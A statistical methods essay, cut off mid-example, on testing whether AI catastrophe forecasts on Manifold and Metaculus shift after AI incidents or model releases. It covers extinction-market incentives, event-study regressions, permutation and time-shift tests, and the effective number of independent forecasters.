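Many AI disaster markets have fewer than ten traders. On Manifold, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders, and *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* had nine traders.

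Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, based on a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, had three traders. It covers the worst three days of AI-caused harm by 2027, measured in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The headline figure was 142, even though the traders gave a 64% chance to a result between 0 and 0.1. Almost all of the 142 must come from the 5% chance they gave to a result of 100 or more. If one trader raised that chance to 8%, the headline figure would rise to well over 200, and a reader who saw only that figure might think expectations had changed dramatically.

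### Why extinction markets don't correct themselves

A small market can still be accurate if anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. In an extinction market, people who bet Yes can't collect if they are right, so they can profit only by selling their shares at a higher price before extinction. People who bet No win in any future where they are alive to spend the mana. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could therefore still do well by betting No.

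That alone would lead traders to buy No until the price of Yes was close to zero, but they have to wait years for their mana and could use it elsewhere in the meantime.

Suppose that an extinction market has five years left and that traders can earn 5% a year on other bets. If the price of Yes is p, a No share costs 1 − p and pays 1 after five years. The same mana would grow elsewhere to (1 − p) × 1.05⁵, or 1.276 × (1 − p). Buying No is the better choice only if this is less than 1, which means

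p > 1 − 1 ÷ 1.276 = 21.6%.

Even a trader certain that humanity will survive has no good reason to push the price down by betting No when it is below about 22%. At 13%, for example, a No bettor would gain 15% over the five years, compared with 28% elsewhere.

| Years to the deadline | Price below which betting No isn't worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 21.6% |
| 10 | 38.6% |
| 35 | 81.9% |
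| 75 | 97.4% |

The 5% is only an illustration. A trader who earns more than that on elections or sport has even less reason to bet on an extinction market that won't resolve for years.

In early 2025, Manifold's extinction markets were all priced between 5% and 13%, within the range where betting No isn't worthwhile. This helps explain how the two markets for 2030 could have different prices. A No bettor in Yudkowsky's market gains nothing by waiting, because the market returns the stakes in 2027.

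An event study is unreliable here even if traders do react to news. Suppose a frightening incident leads a few people to buy Yes and the price rises from 5% to 13%. If they have overreacted, other traders have little to gain from correcting the price. The new price could last for months and look like a considered change of opinion.

Metaculus members have no money tied up, but they don't get their final scores until the question resolves. Someone who answers a question about 2100 may not live to see the score. On an extinction question, people will only be around to see scores if the answer is No, so the lowest forecast will always score best. Members who still give high numbers presumably want to report what they believe.

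### Opinion polls, and some proposed remedies

These problems support the view that many extinction markets are polls weighted by mana. A poll could still be useful for an event study, since it can show whether people became more worried after an incident. But unlike people sampled by a pollster, Manifold's participants choose themselves, and those who bet more mana have more influence on the result.

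Some traders think it is better to bet on smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to collect. The market on 10 million deaths, which has nine traders, belongs to a set of markets with different death tolls but the same rules and deadline. One commenter wrote that these markets "should replace the tired" ones on whether AI will wipe out humanity. The prices below are from April 2025.

| Deaths in one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
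|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

The prices fall at every step, as they should. A researcher could use such a set to see whether an incident made people expect more small accidents without changing their view of the largest ones. But the steps are uneven. The prices imply a 2% chance that the worst disaster kills between 10 million and 100 million people, and a 9% chance that it kills between 100 million and a billion. It's hard to see why the larger range should be more than four times as likely, so this is probably noise from having so few traders.

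Graded markets pay people who bet Yes, but they don't shorten the wait for the payout. Mana earning 5% a year would double over the almost fifteen years from April 2025 to the deadline, so a trader who thought a disaster had a 30% chance would buy Yes only if the price was below about 15%.

Users also disagree about whether the risk of smaller disasters indicates anything about the risk of extinction. On the market about the death of more than 5% of humans, a comment that seems to be Yudkowsky's argues that in most such cases AI kills everyone. In this view, the market is about a narrow and unlikely case in which AI kills about half a billion people and leaves Manifold running. Another user asked why an AI should suddenly go from killing nobody to killing everybody. If death tolls follow a smooth curve, the prices of markets on smaller death tolls help estimate the risk of extinction. If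 the comment attributed to Yudkowsky is right, the price for 1,000 deaths could stay flat while the true risk of extinction doubled.

Smaller disasters are also harder to attribute to AI. A trader asked whether the graded markets would count a pandemic that began with a bioweapon a laboratory had designed with AI. The creator hadn't decided, and said it would depend partly on how much human error was to blame and how much of the weapon's deadliness was due to the AI.

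Loans deal with the wait more directly. Manifold has at times lent traders part of the mana tied up in their bets. If a trader in the five-year extinction market immediately got back 80% of the stake as an interest-free loan, only a fifth would be idle. Betting No would then be worthwhile at any price above about 5%, instead of 22%. A generous loan scheme could make extinction markets much more responsive to people who think the price is too high. But people who bet Yes would still get no payout, even if they were right. A change in the loan terms could also move prices on a day with no AI news.

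A market can also pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome, by scoring them against one another. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) describes one such method. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. Once it ends, the market pays most participants according to how close they came to the final forecast. That forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier ones.

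In reciprocal scoring, members of one group try to predict the median forecast of a separate group, and the organisers reward those who come closest. Metaculus' Peer scores also compare forecasters with one another, but the site can't calculate them until the question resolves.

Scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts solves the payout problem even for extinction, but it rewards forecasters for predicting each other's opinions. A forecaster who thinks an incident has doubled the risk, but expects everyone else to ignore it, would lose points by reporting the higher number. An event study of such forecasts would therefore partly measure how people expected others to react.

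### Did anyone look?

When a question has few participants, one person may cause a jump, and a flat line may mean either that people considered the news and kept their forecasts or that nobody looked at the question. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* makes a related point about accuracy. Ten very good forecasters who meet for one afternoon might beat a crowd of 200 that day, but the crowd may do better over two years because some of its members keep returning.

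When a forecast stays flat after an incident, activity records can help show whether forecasters considered the news. Metaculus's API gives the number of forecasters and the number of forecasts on a question separately. If a question receives fifteen forecasts in the two weeks after an incident and stays at 25%, forecasters probably considered the news and kept their opinion, particularly if several reaffirmed their old numbers. If it receives none, the flat line is no evidence of how forecasters reacted.

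## How can a real shift be told from noise?

Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold move even when there is no AI news. To learn anything from a rise after an incident, a researcher has to work out how large a rise would often happen by chance. Andrews, Farboodi and Björkegren developed methods for doing this with bond yields, and most of them also work for catastrophe questions, with some changes.

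### Choosing the events before looking

Fixing the list of events in advance matters because selection alone can create a convincing effect. If 40 incidents had no effect on a forecast of 5%, the forecast would still drift up or down in the month around each one, typically by 0.28 in log-odds (a figure worked out below). A researcher who studied only the ten incidents with the largest rises would find an average rise of about 0.35, enough to take the forecast from 5% to about 7%.

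Listing famous incidents from memory favours those that moved forecasts, because some incidents became famous by alarming the sort of people who use Metaculus. This mistake is likelier than deliberately choosing incidents that moved forecasts, which few people would do.

A written rule for choosing events reduces this problem. Andrews and Farboodi picked the four AI companies that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of chatbot answers. They included major updates to each company's flagship models and took the dates from the companies' websites where they could. A rule for incidents might require reports in three of ten named newspapers within a week. Each incident should be dated by its first report, since forecasters can't react to harm they haven't heard about. The researcher can publish the rule and the list of events before downloading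 any forecasts.

Even a clear rule leaves room for judgement. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024 and Björkegren dates it to 28 March, presumably because companies can announce a model before people can use it. The dates are almost seven weeks apart, so a researcher who tried both dates and kept the more striking result would have two chances to find an effect by luck.

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, advises against judging significance with the same data used to choose the measure. For example, a researcher could use the 2023 forecasts to choose the length of the event window, then run the test on the 2024 and 2025 forecasts.

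Andrews and Farboodi sort model releases by how the Metaculus date for general AI moved around them. This is reasonable in a study of bonds, because the sorting and the outcome come from different sources. It is riskier in a study of Metaculus itself, where one member might update a timeline question and a catastrophe question on the same visit. Sorting releases by movement in the timeline question would then partly select for movement in the catastrophe question.

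### The regression

A regression can separate the effects of events whose windows overlap. Let x be the log-odds of the forecast and Δxₜ the change in x from day t − 1 to day t. Björkegren's regression compares two types of AI model, but it works equally well for incidents and releases:

Δxₜ = μ + Σᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[t = aᵢ + j] + Σₖ Σⱼ βⱼ · 1[t = rₖ + j] + εₜ

- μ is the normal daily drift.
- aᵢ is the date of incident i, and rₖ is the date of release k.
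- j is the number of days since the event. With a 31-day window it runs from −15 to +15.
- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- αⱼ is the average extra change in the forecast j days after an incident, and βⱼ is the same for releases.
- εₜ is the part of that day's change that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

A computer finds the values of μ, α and β that minimize the sum of the squared ε's. Adding up α from day −15 to day +15 gives the total effect of an average incident, and the running total shows roughly when the reaction came.

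Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and a company releases a model on 5 March. The change in the forecast on 7 March is μ + α₆ + β₂ + ε, where μ is the usual daily change, α₆ is the effect six days after an incident, β₂ is the effect two days after a release, and ε is noise. We can't tell from that day alone how much of the change came from the incident. But the regression also uses other incidents with no release near their sixth day and other releases with no incident near their second day. If every incident came to light on the day of a release, no regression could separate the two effects.

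This version assumes that every incident has the same effect on a given day of its window and that the effects of nearby events add up. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If a minor model comes out ten days after a major one, the regression may attribute some of the major model's effect to the minor one. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their coefficients mix effects from different days if releases differ, but they think adjusting imperfectly for overlap is better than not adjusting for it. The problem is probably worse for incidents, which range from deaths to embarrassing chatbot answers.

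Other news can also move a forecast. Andrews and Farboodi add daily measures of economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news to their regression, along with each measure's values on the previous fifteen days. A natural addition for AI catastrophe forecasts is the daily change in forecasts of nuclear and biological catastrophe. If the AI, nuclear and biological forecasts all rise after a war scare, the rise in the AI forecast probably has little to do with AI.

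### How long should the window be?

Both bond studies allow for leaks by using windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release, and Björkegren also tries five. Andrews and Farboodi expect some information to leak even earlier, which would normally make their estimates too small rather than create a false effect.

The window also has to leave time for people to react. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and commentators blamed it for a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a week later, on 27 January. If investors with money at stake can take a week to react, Metaculus members may take several.

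If daily changes are independent, the noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so lengthening the window from 31 days to 61 raises the noise by 40%. The longer window is worthwhile only if it captures at least 40% more of the reaction.

Accidents rarely leak in advance the way releases do, so a window for incidents alone could start the day before the first report. A direct comparison of incidents with releases is safer with the same window for both, because a longer window for one kind of event would give slow forecasters more time to react to it.

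Researchers who use medians to limit the effect of one extreme jump should take the median of the changes over the whole window, not the median change on each day. Björkegren points out that if every release moves the series by the same amount but on a different day of the window, the median change can be zero on every day. This could easily happen on a quiet Metaculus question, where the forecast doesn't react until somebody next visits.

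### Random dates: the permutation test

Statistical software can use a formula to calculate a margin of error for the total effect. Björkegren tested such margins on random dates and found that the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 91–92% of the time. The intervals were therefore slightly too narrow even for bonds, which trade every day.

A permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation.

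1. Estimate the total effect with the real event dates.
2. Draw the same number of placebo dates at random, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and estimate the total effect again.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Count the placebo effects that are larger than the real one, add one, and divide by 5,001. Do the same for those that are smaller.
5. Double the smaller of the two fractions. The result is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the events had no effect.

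If 49 placebo effects are larger than the real one, the fraction is 50/5,001, or 1%, and the p-value is 2%.

The placebo dates need to match the number of releases in each year because releases became more common. Andrews and Farboodi use six release dates from 2023 and sixteen from 2025. If a forecast rose faster in 2025 for some other reason, a larger share of releases than of evenly spread placebo dates would fall in that year, and releases would seem to affect the forecast more than they did.

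The test assumes that an event was equally likely to fall on any day of a given year and that one event didn't affect the date of another. Companies may well break the second assumption by rushing out a model when a rival launches one. Incidents can cluster too, since one widely read story about a chatbot and a suicide may lead journalists to look for similar cases.

Drawing the placebo dates from another calendar is a useful check. Andrews and Farboodi do this with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and several other kinds of scheduled event, in case AI companies time their releases around those events. For forecasts, suitable dates would be days when Metaculus sent a newsletter or started a tournament, since members then visit the site for reasons unrelated to that day's AI news.

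Testing incidents and releases separately doesn't show whether forecasters react more to one than to the other. Suppose releases have a p-value of 4% and incidents 12%. The two effects could still be the same size, but the effect of incidents would be harder to detect if there were fewer of them. Björkegren's solution is to test the difference directly. Here, that would mean pooling all the event dates, repeatedly drawing random groups of "incidents" and "releases", and calculating the difference between their effects each time. The real difference counts as evidence only if it is larger than nearly all of the random ones.

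### Sliding the series: the time-shift test

The time-shift test makes no assumption about when events happen. The researcher keeps the event dates fixed, shifts the whole forecast series one day at a time, up to 199 days in each direction, and repeats the regression after each shift. If forecasters reacted to the events, the effect should be unusually large with the series in its true position.

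Shuffling the daily changes instead usually fails, as Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. What happens in a series today often depends on what happened yesterday. Shuffling destroys that pattern, which sliding preserves. The shuffled series then tend to produce weak effects, so the effect in the real series looks strong by comparison.

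There are 399 positions, including the true one. If four of the others give a larger effect, the one-sided p-value is 5/200, or 2.5%, and the two-sided p-value is 5%. The divisor is 200 rather than 399 because neighbouring positions give almost the same answer, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

The 200 comes from a proof by Harris. A position is a peak if the effect there is larger than at every other position within 199 days. Any two positions in a run of 200 are at most 199 days apart, so the run can contain at most one peak. If the events had no effect, the true position is no more likely to be a peak than any other, so its chance of being one is at most 1 in 200. Yuan and Shou independently proved the same result, and they add that dividing by 399 would at worst double the rate of false alarms.

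In one of Harris's simulations, an ordinary test usually found a connection between two unrelated series because both changed slowly. A time-shift test with a 5% limit found one in only 10 of 1,000 runs. When the series were connected, the time-shift test detected the connection in 869 of 1,000 runs.

The test requires the daily changes to be stationary, which means they behave the same way throughout the period. This is likely to be untrue for a new Metaculus question, because its forecast often jumps around until more people have answered. Dropping the first few months of data would help.

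It also needs a lot of data on both sides of each event, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out all releases after 7 July 2025. The Metaculus question on a major cyberattack involving a language model was open for only about 470 days. Removing 199 days at each end leaves about ten weeks for a usable event. Shorter shifts are possible, but with fewer than 39 days in each direction, a two-sided p-value can't fall to 5%, however strong the effect is.

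### Bigger events, bigger moves: rank correlation

If forecasters respond to events, larger events should usually cause larger changes in their forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi rank model releases by how far the Metaculus date for general AI moved and by how far bond yields moved, then measure how well the two rankings agree. A study of incidents could rank them by the number of newspaper reports in the first week and by how far a catastrophe forecast moved.

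Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of events and d is the difference between an event's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Incident | Rank by news coverage | Rank by rise in forecast | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

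In this invented example, ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five incidents can come in 120 orders, and eight of those orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 6.7%, and the two-sided p-value is about 13%.

This test is useful because a single very large jump counts only as the highest rank. It assumes that every order is equally likely if the two rankings are unrelated. That assumption fails if both rankings trend over time, for instance because newspapers wrote more about AI each year and forecasts also became more volatile.

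The test can also miss a real effect. If every incident raised the forecast by the same amount, the ranking would be random even though forecasters had reacted every time.

### Testing many questions at once

Testing ten unrelated questions at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by ten. This is too strict for questions that move together, because ten nearly identical series don't give ten separate chances of a false alarm.

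Andrews and Farboodi's correction takes this into account. For each set of placebo dates, they calculate the effect on every bond series and keep only the largest and the smallest. The largest real effect then has to be unusually large compared with the largest placebo effects, and the smallest has to be unusually small compared with the smallest placebo effects. If the series move together, the largest of ten effects is hardly bigger than any one of them, so the correction is mild.

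Catastrophe forecasts vary greatly in how noisy they are, unlike bond yields, which share a scale. Without an adjustment, the largest placebo effect would nearly always come from the noisiest Manifold market, and the effect on a steady Metaculus question could never exceed it. Dividing each question's effect by the typical size of its own placebo effects would solve this.

A researcher who tries two windows also needs to correct for testing twice. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value, so p-values of 3% and 20% would give 6% overall.

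A result with a low p-value can still depend on one or two events. Andrews and Farboodi repeat their analysis leaving out each release in turn, then each pair, then each group of three. Doing the same for ten incidents would take 175 extra estimates, which a computer can easily run. If the effect disappears whenever one particular incident is left out, the result is evidence about that incident rather than about incidents in general.

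### Questions with few forecasts or trades

Financial researchers have long had to deal with shares that don't trade every day, and they have developed several remedies. If a share last traded on Tuesday, its price on Wednesday evening is still Tuesday's, and Wednesday's news won't affect it until the share next trades.

The simplest test is to measure the change in log-odds from the last trade before an event to the first trade after it, and compare it with the typical change over a gap of that length. If the typical daily change is 0.05, the typical change over nine days should be 0.05 × √9, or 0.15. A rise of 0.30 over those nine days is therefore twice the typical size.

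This works for Manifold, where each trade sets a new price. On Metaculus, where one new forecast may hardly move the community prediction, it makes more sense to wait until about √n members have made or updated a forecast, which is six people for the 1,000-death question. If that takes five months, we can't learn much from the question about the incident's effect on forecasts.

Leaving out windows with too few forecasts creates a bias. People are more likely to visit a question when something has alarmed them, so the remaining windows will tend to be those in which forecasters reacted. The researcher should report the average effect both with and without the excluded windows.

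Two other remedies correct the measured link between a share and the overall market, which event studies use to calculate the share's normal return. In 1977 Myron Scholes and Joseph Williams proposed estimating how the share's return moved with the market's return on the previous day, the same day and the next day, then adding the three estimates and dividing by 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the market's returns on consecutive days. In 1979 Elroy Dimson proposed adding up estimates over more days before and after.

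AI catastrophe forecasts have no overall market to be compared with, so neither method applies directly. If a forecast of nuclear catastrophe serves as a control, Dimson's idea is useful because the two forecasts may move on the same news weeks apart, and the Scholes–Williams adjustment allows for only a day's difference. The regression already does something similar to Dimson's method for the effect of the event itself, since it adds up the changes over every day of the window.

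Charles Corrado's 1989 rank test replaces each daily change with its rank among all the changes in the series. The researcher then checks whether the ranks on event days are unusually high or low. The test works well for Manifold, where one newcomer with 1,000 mana can move the price of a small market from 5% to 99%. In a rank test, that jump counts for little more than any other rise.

Ranking daily changes works poorly for a thinly traded series because most of the changes are zero. Suppose a forecast rises on 15 days of the year, falls on 15 and stays the same on 335. The 335 unchanged days tie for the middle rank, 183. Any rise, however small, ranks between 351 and 365, so a change from 5.0% to 5.1% counts almost as much as a doubling. Ranking changes over whole windows instead of single days reduces the number of ties but doesn't eliminate them. Andrews and Farboodi found that the forecast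 on one popular Metaculus question, already above 95% for most of the period, didn't change around 18 of their 30 release dates.

### What size of shift could a study detect?

If a study finds no effect, forecasters may not have reacted, or the study may have been too small to tell. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true shift that a test would probably find, helps distinguish these cases. The inputs below are made up for illustration: a daily standard deviation (the typical size of a daily change) of 0.05 in log-odds, a 31-day window and ten incidents.

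1. Over 31 days, the typical random change is 0.05 × √31 = 0.28.
2. Averaging over ten incidents reduces this to 0.28 ÷ √10 = 0.088.
3. For an 80% chance of finding a shift with a two-sided 5% test, the true shift has to be about 2.8 times as large as the noise. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The result is 2.8 × 0.088 = 0.25.
4. At 5% the log-odds are −2.94. Adding 0.25 gives about −2.70, or 6.3%.

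The study would therefore probably find an average rise from 5% to 6.3%, but could easily miss one from 5% to 5.5%. The same calculation gives these results for other designs, all starting from 5%.

| Number of events | 11-day window | 31-day window | 61-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 5.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

With a 31-day window, a single incident would have to double the forecast before a researcher could be reasonably sure of detecting the shift. The figures for 30 events are too optimistic for AI releases because many of their windows overlap. These figures also depend on forecasters reacting within the window. If only half of the reaction comes in time, the full effect has to be twice as large in log-odds to be detected.

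The daily standard deviation matters as much as the number of events. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.05, ten incidents and a 31-day window would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%. The best way to estimate the noise over that window is to measure how much the forecast changed over ordinary 31-day stretches. Multiplying the daily figure by √31 can overstate the noise, because traders often quickly reverse each other's price moves.

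The same arithmetic applies to long-term changes. With a daily standard deviation of 0.05, a forecast would typically move by 0.87 in log-odds over 300 days without any special cause. The 1,000-death question rose from 25% to 40% over about 300 days, a log-odds change of only 0.69. If that question is as noisy as the example, noise alone could explain the rise.

### Does the forecast move too much overall?

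*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of whether a forecast moves more than it should over its whole life. Unlike an event study, the test doesn't require a list of events.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, measured in probabilities instead of log-odds. It defines uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

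To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's, and write E for the average over everything that might happen. A rational forecaster's q must equal p on average, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The expected squared change is therefore E(q²) − p². If uncertainty is measured as p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow, its expected fall is p − p² − E(q) + E(q²), which is also E(q²) − p² because E(q) = p. The expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty are equal for every later day too, so their expected totals are equal.

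No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the starting forecast. For a forecast that starts at 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

If nothing is learned until the last day, a 5% forecast makes a single jump. It has a 95% chance of falling to zero, a squared change of 0.0025, and a 5% chance of rising to 100%, a squared change of 0.9025. The average is 0.0475, as it should be, and nearly all of it comes from the rare case in which the catastrophe happens. An AI catastrophe question that resolves No should therefore often show much less movement than 0.0475, so a calm series isn't evidence that forecasters ignored the news.

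Too much movement is easier to recognise in principle. Each time a forecast goes from 5% to 8% and back, it adds 0.0018 to its total movement, so about 26 round trips reach the expected total. That many wouldn't prove that anybody was irrational, because the total varies so much between possible outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster's movement has at most a 5% chance of reaching twenty times its expected value. For a forecast that starts at 5%, that threshold is 0.95, which would take more than 500 round trips to reach.

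Combining many questions makes the test much stronger, but the paper's rule of thumb is to use it only on data with a total movement of at least 3. At a movement of 0.0475 per question, reaching that total would take about 63 questions. If the forecasts were accurate, about three of the 63 would end in catastrophe.

Most catastrophe questions are also still open. For those, the researcher compares movement with the fall in uncertainty so far. But when a forecast rises from 5% to 8%, uncertainty increases from 0.0475 to 0.0736. Any such rise therefore counts as excess movement, even if forecasters learned something important and responded correctly. The result for a single question is weak evidence, and several questions that all respond to the same AI news aren't much better than one.

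Rounding can also inflate movement. If the site displays a rise of 0.2 points as a full point, the squared change is 25 times its true size. Augenblick and Rabin found that modest rounding generally has little effect on their test, but it could matter for forecasts this close to zero.

The test has worked better on ordinary events. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal once very rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed.

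If people who forecast AI catastrophes behave like the geopolitical forecasters, they will overreact to some incidents. One sign would be a forecast that jumps after an alarming story and returns to its old level a month or two later. A 31-day window would record the jump but miss the return, so a researcher who finds an effect should follow the running total for a couple more months to see whether it lasts.

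## How independent are the forecasters?

Metaculus's 100-death question had 141 forecasters by October 2025. If they read the same websites and watch the same community prediction, their combined forecast may contain no more information than that of three independent forecasters. Similarly, a study that finds five markets rising after an incident could overstate its evidence if it treats them as independent.

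Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power as independent methods, and think the signal is stronger because all three have shifted toward earlier dates for AGI. They also warn that the platforms may attract mainly technologists. If so, the methods are less independent than they seem, because a Metaculus member who has read one of the computing-power models may be repeating its forecast.

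### Who forecasts AI risk?

Nobody seems to have published how many people forecast AI risk on both Metaculus and Manifold, or how many of them work at AI companies. The available evidence is a few small surveys and some individual cases.

A commenter on Manifold wrote that many of the site's first members came from LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky started, and that Yudkowsky is active on Manifold himself. That is one person's recollection, but it fits *Survey Results Pt. 4*, a blogger's report on a poll of about 150 Manifold users. The poll included Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A near-perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Professional philosophers are divided, with slightly more taking both boxes. On Manifold, 129 people took only the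 closed box, 13 took both and 11 were undecided. The blogger wasn't surprised, because people on LessWrong also tend to take only the closed box.

The survey respondents disagreed a great deal about AI. One gave a 90% chance that everyone dies, another put the risk at about 15%, and a third didn't expect a superhuman AI to go rogue in the next 100 years. The survey was long and voluntary, so they may be keener than the average user.

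LessWrong also overlaps with neighbouring communities. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 88 of 184 LessWrong respondents had also taken that year's survey of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. A year later, 28% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves members of the effective altruism movement and another 35% said "sorta". In the same survey, 16% worked in AI or studied it. The respondents are forum readers, many of whom may never have made a public forecast.

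Less is known about Metaculus. In April 2023, an employee posted about a survey of the site's members (christian, 2023, *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results*). When inviting people to take a survey, christian had called it the first in nearly three years. Surveys that far apart can't show whether the membership changed around a particular release or incident. By August 2022, Metaculus had also received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the effective altruism movement.

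Some people forecast on both Manifold and Metaculus. One of them wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post *Manifold Markets isn't very good* and reports ranking reasonably well on both sites, with a streak of about 400 days on Manifold. Manifold also told its investors that it has users at AI companies.

### Why five markets may not be five witnesses

Suppose an AI system causes a fatal accident, and five catastrophe forecasts on three sites rise within days. This could happen in at least three ways without five separate groups having judged the accident.

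When five forecasts rise together, the same people may have moved all of them. One worried user could raise several small Manifold markets in a few minutes and then update a Metaculus forecast. Treating these as five independent reactions would count that person five times. Rises within the same hour would be some evidence of this.

Forecasters may also copy a figure they can see. If a Manifold price goes from 5% to 8%, a Metaculus member who hasn't read about the accident may notice the new price and go from 5% to 6.5%. The Metaculus forecast then adds no information about the accident and moves later, perhaps after the event window has closed. Copying can also hide a reaction. Someone who thinks the risk is 15% may enter 8% because the community prediction is 6% and 15% feels extreme.

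Copying has limits, though. Sarma and colleagues note that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of organised discussion. If that much discussion didn't produce agreement, seeing other people's forecasts probably won't either.

Reading the same posts is harder to correct for, because everyone really does change their mind. Suppose the accident happened on Monday, and a popular LessWrong post on Wednesday argued that it was a warning of worse to come. Hundreds of people read the post, thought about it and raised their forecasts without looking at anyone else's. If the most popular post that week had instead called the accident an ordinary engineering failure, all five forecasts might have stayed flat, so the study would be measuring the effect of one writer's interpretation. A researcher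 can check for this by adding the dates of widely read posts to the list of events and seeing whether the forecasts moved on Monday or on Wednesday.

### The effective number of forecasters

A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters who would be worth as much as a larger, overlapping group.

Let n be the number of forecasters and σ² the variance of each one's change over a month, a measure of how much it typically varies. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's changes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average change is then

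[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The nσ² comes from each person's own variation, and the other term in the square brackets comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people who tend to move together. An average of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.3, 141 forecasters are equivalent to 141 ÷ (1 + 140 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent ones. The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for these questions, but the result is low unless the correlation is close to zero.

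| Correlation (ρ) | 5 forecasters | 41 forecasters | 141 forecasters | 468 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 29 | 59 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between forecasters is ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 41 forecasters to 468 raises the effective number only from about 3.2 to 3.3. The extra weight Metaculus gives to recent forecasts matters much less than the correlation, lowering the 3.3 to about 3.2.

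If 141 people all raise their forecasts because of an accident, that shared movement is what the study is looking for. The ρ in the formula should describe how they move together for other reasons, so a researcher should estimate it from ordinary weeks. If one member's forecast changes by 0.50 in log-odds over a typical quiet month, while the average of all 141 changes by 0.28, the effective number of forecasters is (0.50 ÷ 0.28)², or about 3.2. If the members were independent, their average would have changed by only about 0.04.

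A permutation test on a single question accounts for overlap among forecasters because it measures noise from the group forecast itself. The overlap causes errors when a researcher calculates a margin of error from the number of forecasters, or combines several questions as if they were unrelated.

The formula also applies to markets. If the changes in five markets have a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent markets. Treating all five as independent would make the margin of error about half as wide as it should be, and a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 34% of the time.

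### Clustering by person and by event

The usual remedy is clustering, which means treating related observations as a group when calculating the margin of error. Suppose 50 people each answer three catastrophe questions, and a researcher records how every forecast changes around four incidents, for a total of 600 changes.

| Incident | Average of its 150 changes (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| A | +0.30 |
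| B | +0.02 |
| C | +0.12 |
| D | −0.04 |

The overall average change is +0.10. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the researcher treats all 600 as independent, the standard error is 0.5 ÷ √600, or about 0.02. The average is then almost five standard errors from zero, which looks like very strong evidence of an effect.

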